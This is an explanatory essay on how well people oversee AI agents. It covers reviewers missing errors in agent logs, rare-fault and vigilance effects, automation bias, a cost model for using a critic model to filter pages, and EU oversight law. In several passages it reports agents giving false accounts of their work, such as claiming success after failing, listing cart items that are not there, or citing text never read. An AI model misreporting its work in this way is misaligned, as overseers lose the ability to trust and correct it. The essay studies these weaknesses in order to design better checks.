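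The billing program ignored refunds, but rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the defect. A €50 charge followed by a €50 refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero and the program would give €50. Anyone can read that number, but it is harder to think of the test and know what the answer should be.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, and one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so this is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, people who supervise a mostly reliable agent will rarely see the visible failures that make them look closely.

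### Reading the agent's own account

An agent that browses the web usually leaves a record of its steps, with explanations and screenshots, for a person to check afterwards. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in such records, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, people worked with the agent on tasks such as calculating how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The final answer was wrong in 10 of 12 attempts at that task. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six people noticed. On another task, someone read in the written record that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although they needed no expertise to see that the cart in the browser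 held only two.

The second study compared ways of summarizing the record. People caught 39% of the wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when they had a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different questions, so the formats may not explain the whole difference. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

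For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the list of requirements, with links to the evidence for each. People judged 77.1% of answers correctly with it, compared with 72.9% using the ordinary record. The detailed results imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The improvement came from two correct answers that people had rejected when using the ordinary record.

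The new interface helped people find errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6. The design may have contributed to this, because a requirement got a green tick whenever the agent's record listed it as met, even if it wasn't.

Professional developers also rely heavily on agents' reports. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers work. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Afterwards, they often treated its plan as an accurate account of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was right. *Looks Fine to Me* shows that passing tests can be very poor evidence that code is right.

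The developers also tended to trust agents most in the areas they knew least about. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. This developer had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another felt more confident when two agents gave similar answers, although models often make the same errors.

These interviews show that developers adjust how closely they supervise an agent. Some let it "run wild" on a prototype, while one who worked on a larger system read and approved every line. Interviews can't measure how many errors the developers missed.

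### Watching an agent use a website

Dark patterns are website designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make. Examples include a pre-ticked consent box and a false claim that a product has nearly sold out. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two people did eight tasks alone. In the other eight, they watched a recording of OpenAI's agent Operator and could stop it if they disagreed with what it was doing.

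Tang and colleagues write that people were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks when supervising, but their detailed results show improvement in only ten. Scores were tied at 100% in four tasks and got worse in two. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person could change a score by about nine percentage points.

The comparison also overstates how well the supervisors did, because it sets a person working alone against a person and an agent together. In an earlier test without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations. Between 91 and 100% of supervisors avoided each of those 11, but if Operator did the same in the recordings, they only had to let it continue.

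In the other five tasks, Operator had stopped to ask the user what to do. These tasks say more about what a person contributes:

| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| A confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| A harmful default setting | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Pressure to share personal data | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information in disguise | 20.0% | 33.3% |
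| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Supervisors did better than people working alone on four of the five manipulations, perhaps because they were quick to stop an agent that did something unexpected. But on three of the five, at least half of the supervisors still failed to avoid the manipulation.

Supervisors also paid less attention to the rest of the page. Several looked only at the product or browser tab the agent had chosen. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." People reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it fits the supervisors' accounts of where they looked.

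### Rare faults are easier to miss

Faults are rare in a good agent's work, which makes them harder for a supervisor to catch. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched pictures for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. Untrained people can miss 40% or more when targets appear in at most a tenth of the pictures, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

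The mammogram study comes closest to directly testing whether people notice what they are able to see. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe compared how often expert readers missed the same cancers in two settings. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a trade-press article, reports that they missed 30% in the clinic, where cancers are rare, and 12% in the setting where cancers were common. The images were equally clear in both settings, so experts were able to find many of the cancers missed in the clinic.

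People miss extremely rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The original paper, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), found that detection rose roughly with the logarithm of how often an item appeared.

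This matters for agents because a reviewer has to look for many kinds of fault at once. Even if one page in 20 has a fault, a particular kind, such as one panel covering another, might appear on only one page in 1,000.

A more reliable agent is still better overall because fewer faults get through, though the reviewer has to inspect more pages for each fault caught. Suppose a person reviews 1,000 pages and misses faults at the rates in the 2005 experiment. If half the pages have a fault, the person catches 465 and misses 35. If only 1% do, the person catches seven and misses three.

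One reason for the misses may be that people stop concentrating. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tested 60 members of the public with targets in either 10% or 50% of the pictures, and concluded that mind wandering was the main cause of misses when targets were rare. If so, training people to recognize faults better would not solve most of the problem, because they can already recognize them when they are paying attention.

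### Attention fades during a long watch

In the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more signs of submarines the longer they watched their screens. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then studied the problem in the laboratory with a simulated display called the Clock Test. His results, published in 1948, showed that accuracy fell by about 10 percent after 30 minutes and then declined more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, later studies found that at least half of the final loss usually comes within the first 15 minutes.

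Researchers still disagree about whether people become worse at telling a signal from the background or less willing to report one when they are unsure. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review 75 years of research in *The vigilance decrement* and point to a third possibility, that people may not be attending to the display at all for part of the time. This is hard to tell apart from the other two because a person whose attention has drifted makes fewer reports, both correct and false.

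Studies of long watches and studies of rare targets apply to different kinds of supervision. In a long watch, such as monitoring radar, the signal is usually brief, so a moment's inattention is enough to miss it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that medical scans stay on the screen until the reader moves on. Watching an agent click through a program is more like watching radar, while reviewing its finished pages is more like reading scans. The developers in the interviews rarely watched agents live, so the rarity of faults is probably a bigger problem for them than long watches.

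Neither kind of research used AI agents. Real reviewers may also have more reason to care than laboratory volunteers, although the radar operators missed submarines despite being trained and strongly motivated.

### When the AI has already given an answer

A supervisor normally sees the agent's answer before forming an independent view, and that answer can change the supervisor's conclusion. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it.

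*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the right rating.

| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
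| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Some of the difference arises because correct suggestions helped the readers, so wrong suggestions did less harm than these figures seem to show. The suggestions also came from the researchers, not from a working AI system. But even the very experienced readers, whose job is to judge such images, got fewer than half right when the suggestion was wrong.

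*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals that did compare AI-assisted work with unaided work. Correct AI advice made the professionals much more likely to be right, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. The review also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations don't reliably help. Similarly, people using the improved interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested grew more confident in wrong answers.

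People can also go wrong by failing to act because the AI gave no warning, a mistake that *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes from following bad advice. This is a particular danger with agents, which often report success when they have failed. In Timeline-Bench, video-editing agents did so in nearly all of their failed runs.

Most of this evidence comes from medicine, where the AI offers an opinion about an image or a patient. Supervisors may be less easily swayed when an agent's own work has a visual fault, because a clipped heading on a poster still looks clipped after the agent says the poster is finished. But a supervisor who is told the poster is finished may not look at it.

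### What shows in the finished work

Even an attentive supervisor can see only some kinds of error. In the study by Tang and colleagues, 70% of people working alone noticed and corrected an extra item in their shopping cart. The item was on the screen, and they knew they hadn't wanted it. Only 20% avoided the manipulation that disguised important information.

The table gives some examples, several of them from studies of agents, and what a person would need to find each error.

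| Error | What a person needs to find it |
|---|---|
| A poster's heading runs off the edge | A close look |
| A shopping cart holds an extra item | A look, and knowing what the order should be |
| A spreadsheet contains invented figures | The original bills |
| A program ignores refunds | A test with a refund, and the right answer |
| A website shows customers' invoices to strangers | Knowledge of security, or a deliberate attempt to break in |

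An untrained person can handle the first two and, given the bills and enough time, the third. They can also find the refund error without programming knowledge if they can run the program and think of the right test. But a page with a security flaw can look exactly like a safe one, so being better than a model at counting objects or spotting misaligned boxes doesn't help people find it. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite earlier research that found security flaws in AI-written code, as well as cases where agents' code passed its tests but didn't work.

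Wrong calculations are easy to confuse with visible errors because the result is on the screen. But if an invoice shows a total of €480 when it should be €408, people have to add up the items or remember the price to know that the total is wrong.

Whether an error is visible also depends on how the supervisor sees the work. The defect that only one of 12 people fixed was a single comparison in the code that used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". In a printed timetable, the same defect would merge a class from nine to ten and another from ten to eleven into one two-hour class, which the teacher of the second class would probably notice.

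So perceptual skill helps supervisors when the fault is visible, they are looking at it, and they know how the work should look. They can't use it to work out what the client asked for, which source the agent should have used, or whether a button charges the right card. People can also mistake a partial check for a full one. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants often checked the parts that were easy to judge, such as the arithmetic or whether the screenshots matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere.

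## How should a human check be designed?

A good check gives a person only the decisions worth their time, shows them the finished work, and asks a question they can't answer without looking at it. It also measures how many faults they catch. Researchers have tested only parts of this design. In the worked example below, a small critic model cuts the time to review 1,000 pages from 8.3 hours to 1.1, but about five times as many faults get through.

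| Design choice | Tested or inferred? |
|---|---|
| Send only some decisions to a person | Inferred, though researchers have tested critics as filters for other models |
| Show the finished work in place of the agent's report | Inferred from mistakes people made when they relied on reports |
| Ask a specific question in place of "approve?" | Partly tested, in small studies with mixed results |
| Plant known faults to measure reviewers | Used in experiments on supervision, but its value in routine work is inferred |
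| Check a random sample | Inferred from statistics |
| Repeat the comparison after every change of model or harness | Inferred from how much scores move |

### Which decisions should go to a person?

A decision is worth sending to an untrained person if the fault is visible, models often miss it, and code alone can't identify it. It's worth having a person check for touching letters, most of which Gemini 4 Argon missed in *ScreenProof*, but not for words broken in the middle, because the best models find nearly all of them. Code can find overlapping panels, and a person can then judge whether the overlap looks intended. A designer who knows a phone maker's style guide should check whether icons follow it.

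A check before the agent acts can let users clarify the task or change the plan, as well as block mistakes. Magentic-UI, the web agent in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, lets users edit its plan before it starts and needs their approval before it does anything irreversible, such as making a payment. People liked it when the agent asked them to clarify the task, especially if it grouped its questions into one interruption. When it stopped for approval, some wanted to be able to suggest an alternative instead of only accepting or rejecting the action.

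### Show the work itself

A reviewer should open the page, poster or shopping cart that the agent produced. The person who believed a log listing three items could have opened the cart and seen that it held only two. The reviewer also needs to see the work at full size, since people do much worse on small details when they can't zoom in.

An agent's screenshots don't always show the evidence a reviewer needs. While preparing one of their studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that some screenshots showed pages that hadn't finished loading, and that the agent sometimes cited text it had never scrolled to. They had to take the missing screenshots by hand. In ordinary use nobody would do that, so the reviewer wouldn't see the evidence.

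The record of the agent's steps is still useful. When people were shown only a list of requirements and assumptions, some felt lost, and they went back to the full record eight times, compared with twice when they were shown a short summary with citations. It is probably safest to show the product first and keep the record one click away.

### Ask something that requires a look

People can answer an approval prompt without examining what they are approving. *Looks Fine to Me* interviewed 12 AI users, some of whom described approving commands unread or keeping a long exchange going with replies such as "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this".

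For a poster, a better check might ask for the last word of the heading, the number of logos, and whether any text touches an edge. The reviewer has to look at the poster to answer, and a wrong count shows they didn't look carefully. Nobody has tested these particular questions.

In the closest study, by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants caught more wrong answers with a list of requirements and assumptions than with a flowchart of the agent's steps. They also took longer with the list, about nine minutes per wrong answer compared with seven, and the full interface built around it barely improved accuracy. That interface ticked off requirements based on the agent's own record. Leaving the boxes empty for the reviewer to fill in might work better, but this is also untested.

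Specific questions also narrow what people look for. Someone who checks three things on a poster may miss a fourth, so the list should change from time to time and end with an open question, such as "What else looks wrong?"

### A worked example with 1,000 pages

Suppose an agent generates 1,000 pages and 100 of them have a fault. A person takes 30 seconds per page and catches 90% of the faulty pages they look at. If they review every page, they spend 8.3 hours and miss 10 faulty pages.

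The alternative is to run ProofJudge, the small critic from *ScreenProof*, on every page and give the person only the pages it flags. Sun and colleagues don't report what share of faulty pages it flags, but their other figures imply it. ProofJudge flags 42% of the 2,765 test pages, 2% of the 120 clean real pages and 9% of the 487 clean generated pages:

- All flagged pages: 0.42 × 2,765 ≈ 1,161.
- Clean pages flagged: 0.02 × 120 + 0.09 × 487 ≈ 46.
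- Faulty pages flagged: 1,161 − 46 = 1,115 of 2,158, or about 52%.

Of the 1,000 pages, the critic would flag 52 of the 100 faulty ones and 81 of the 900 clean ones, or 133 in total. The person would review those 133 pages in 1.1 hours and catch 90% of the 52 faulty ones, or about 47. The other 53 faulty pages would get through, 48 because the critic never flagged them and five because the person missed them.

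| What the person reviews | Pages | Time | Faulty pages caught | Faulty pages missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 8.3 hours | 90 | 10 |
| Pages the critic flags | 133 | 1.1 hours | 47 | 53 |
| Pages picked at random | 133 | 1.1 hours | 12 | 88 |

If the person has only about an hour, the critic is worth using because it helps them catch about four times as many faults as checking pages at random. Reviewing everything is much safer if they have all day.

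The 30 seconds and the 90% are guesses, and the calculation assumes that the person never rejects a good page. The figure of 100 faulty pages has a little support. Two AI judges found a general defect, usually an overlap, on 11% and 14% of 64 generated pages that Sun and colleagues used as starting points. The critic's rates come from artificial faults, more than half of which were mismatched styles or components. ProofJudge often misses those, so it would probably do better on an agent whose faults were mostly overlaps and missing images.

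The reviewer also has to look at the whole page. ProofJudge draws its box around the right element for only about 40% of faults, so on some faulty pages it flags the wrong element. Someone who checked only inside the boxes would catch about 36 faults instead of 47.

### Changing the assumptions

If a share p of N pages is faulty, the critic flags a share c of the faulty pages and f of the clean ones, and the person catches a share h of the faulty pages they see, then

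pages to review = N × (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

faulty pages missed = N × p × (1 − c × h).

The table uses the same critic throughout. Reviewing everything always takes 8.3 hours.

| Faulty pages in 1,000 | Person catches | Missed when reviewing everything | Missed with the critic | Time with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1 | 5 | 0.8 hours |
| 100 | 90% | 10 | 53 | 1.1 hours |
| 300 | 90% | 30 | 160 | 1.8 hours |
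| 100 | 70% | 30 | 64 | 1.1 hours |
| 100 | 50% | 50 | 74 | 1.1 hours |

With 100 faulty pages, reviewing everything takes 7.2 more hours and catches 43 more faults, or about ten minutes of work per extra fault. With ten faulty pages, each extra fault takes about an hour and three-quarters to catch. So a full review might be worthwhile for a shop's checkout pages even when faults are rare, but not for an internal newsletter.

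The person's recall may also depend on the method, because people miss more faults when faults are rare. With the critic, 39% of the pages the person sees are faulty, compared with 10% in a full review. If eight hours of mostly clean pages lowered the person's recall to 50%, a full review would miss 50 faults. If the same person caught 90% of the faulty pages in the critic's smaller set, using the critic would miss 53. The two methods would then be about equally safe, but using the critic would take less than a seventh of the time. Nobody has measured whether recall changes this much on generated pages.

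A different critic can change the result even more. On real Android screenshots with more obvious faults, Gemini 4 Argon flagged 96% of the faulty screens and 28% of the normal ones. At those rates, the person would review 348 of the 1,000 pages in 2.9 hours and miss 14 faults, four more than with a full review. On the same screenshots, ProofJudge flagged 71% of the faulty screens and 25% of the normal ones, so the person would spend 2.5 hours and miss 36 faults.

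Argon costs $4.42 per 1,000 pages and ProofJudge costs $0.04, but both are much cheaper than a person, who would cost $167 for a full review at $20 an hour. It therefore makes sense to choose a critic by how well it finds the faults the agent actually makes, and to give price very little weight.

### Planted faults and random samples

The calculation depends on the reviewer's recall, which most organizations don't know. They could measure it by mixing pages with known faults into the reviewer's work and counting how many the reviewer catches. A program like the one behind *ScreenProof*, which adds faults to clean pages, could make these test pages.

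A few planted faults aren't enough to estimate a reviewer's recall reliably. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 has a measured recall of 70%, but their true recall could be between about 46% and 88%. If they catch 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 79%.

The planted faults also need to be as hard to see as the agent's own. Even faults of the same type can differ greatly. In *ScreenProof*, a typical colour fault in the test set changed 2.6% of the pixels in its box, while one in the training set changed about a third. A reviewer who caught every colour fault in the training set might still miss most of those in the test set.

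Planting faults could also give people more reason to keep looking, because it makes faults less rare. But it adds work, and someone has to make sure no planted fault reaches a customer.

Planted faults don't show what the critic misses among the pages it passes. For that, the person can check a random sample. In the example, 867 pages go unflagged and 48 of them are faulty. A sample of 100 takes 50 minutes, and the person would expect to find about five faulty pages. Scaling up and allowing for the person's 90% recall gives the right total:

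5 ÷ 100 ÷ 0.9 × 867 ≈ 48.

The estimate is rough, since finding five in 100 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 11%. But it would show that the critic is missing far more than a handful of faults. The sample has to be random, because people who choose what to check tend to pick what already looks suspicious. One interviewee in *Looks Fine to Me* said they didn't go through much of an agent's work "unless it is not working".

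### Repeat the comparison after each change

A new model or harness can make earlier measurements useless. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness, so a model may need retesting even if only its harness changes. Whoever runs the check should give the same sample of pages to the person and the new system, then reconsider which decisions need a person.

The sample should include every kind of page the agent makes. An early version of ProofJudge found 15 of 24 mismatched corner radii on a media player with large round buttons. On the main test it found only one of 24, although the changes were about the same size.

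Small differences may also be noise. On a set of 138 pages, Gemini 4 Argon had an F1 of 0.33 in one run and 0.25 in another with identical settings. Someone who had updated the model between the two runs could easily have attributed the difference to the update.

### Does human feedback make agents' work better?

A check can also improve the work if the agent gets the reviewer's comments and tries again. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of this, gave three agents 322 jobs that clients on the freelance marketplace Upwork had paid freelancers to do. The researchers chose simple jobs with clear requirements, in fields such as writing, engineering, translation and web development.

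For each job, an expert freelancer wrote five to 20 criteria, such as a word count or a required chart. Each criterion had to be objective and quick to check, ideally within a minute or two. A job counted as complete only if the work met every criterion labelled critical or important. Experts marked the work against each criterion and explained their marks. If the work failed, the agent could use those explanations in a second attempt.

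| Agent | Complete on first attempt | Complete after one round of feedback | Retried jobs rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

VentureBeat reported the result as an improvement of "up to 70%", which is the relative gain for GPT-5. GPT-5's completion rate rose by 14 percentage points, but most retried jobs still failed.

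VentureBeat also reports that a round of review took an average of 20 minutes. Since agents rescued about one retried job in four to six, each rescue took roughly an hour and a half to two hours of expert time, not counting reviews of work that was already good. Yi and colleagues give a formula for deciding when this is worthwhile. If a more expensive method costs c₂ and succeeds with probability s₂, and a cheaper one costs c₁ and succeeds with probability s₁, the expensive method pays when the job is worth more than

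(c₂ − c₁) ÷ (s₂ − s₁).

If one review added $20 to the cost of every job and raised the success rate by 14 percentage points, it would pay for itself on jobs worth more than about $143.

Yi and colleagues never let the agents try again without feedback, a serious gap that they acknowledge. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the second chance alone. They also didn't measure how often two reviewers would agree. The agents were basic even for 2025, with no web access, and current ones would complete more jobs unaided. Upwork, which ran the study, has a commercial interest in showing that agents need freelancers.

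More importantly, the reviewers were highly rated professionals working in their own fields, and they knew what a client would expect. The study is evidence that expert feedback can help an agent, but it doesn't show that an untrained person who merely sees better than the agent could give equally useful comments. An untrained reviewer could point out that a heading is cut off, but might not notice that a structural drawing omits a load.

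In laboratory studies, adding a person to an AI system does not always improve the results. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite Collaborative Gym, a test in which agents did better when they worked with a person, although communication broke down at some point in 65% of the cases with real users. They also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

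### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes remote biometric identification. An agent that lays out posters would probably fall outside it. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, and the measures must fit the risk, the context and how autonomous the system is. The people responsible for oversight must be able to:

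- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work.

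These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, starts them on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that falls under the product laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

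Article 14 of the EU AI Act lists what overseers must be able to do, but it sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. An overseer could have every listed ability and still approve everything unread. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) identifies effective oversight as a requirement that traditional compliance tests can't easily cover. Planting faults in the work under review would let regulators and companies measure the share that overseers catch, although the Act doesn't mention this method.

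The duty to stay aware of automation bias may be an especially weak safeguard. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the implications of writing this psychological concept into law and conclude that effective safeguards will need more research on how people work with AI. One interviewee in *Looks Fine to Me* already knew that they weren't checking properly and called it "more of a discipline problem". Telling such a person about automation bias would probably change little.

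### Will these checks become a formality?

As agents improve, reviewers will see fewer faults and may stop looking. Another interviewee said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Models may also overtake people at the judgement the check relies on. The organization would then be paying for a formality, and might take more risks because it believed someone was checking.

For routine work, this objection is largely right. If only one page in 1,000 is faulty, a person who catches 90% of faults needs more than nine hours, on average, to find one. People would probably catch less than 90% when faults are that rare. Most organizations should stop reviewing every page well before that point, but they could keep checking a small random sample to see whether the fault rate rises again after an update.

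A check that stops just one costly mistake a year, such as a wrong payment, may still be worth the trouble, provided that reviewers would really catch it. The organization can test this by planting faults. If reviewers catch few of them, the check is a formality, and the organization can redesign or drop it. If a model catches more of them than the reviewers do, it should take over that part of the job.

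Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also argue that people will still need to review the work because they often don't know exactly what they want until they see it. In the aquarium-pass task, ticket prices varied by day. Of the three people who noticed a problem with the agent's price, one wanted the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. In another task, one of the same three people was supposed to get all six tuna appetizers on a recipe site, got five, and decided that was probably enough. A better model couldn't have settled these questions alone, because the answers depended on the user.

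This is a good argument for keeping people involved, but in a different role. They would decide what counts as good work, which doesn't require them to see better than the model. It is also a reason to ask some questions earlier, since choosing between an average and a weekend price takes a moment at the start, but making that choice at the end may mean redoing the work.

People who only supervise may also lose the skill they need to step in, a risk the researcher Lisanne Bainbridge counted among the "ironies of automation". One interviewee in *Looks Fine to Me* said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now wrote all their code. Visual checks probably suffer less from this problem than most checks, since nobody needs regular practice to see that a heading runs off the page.
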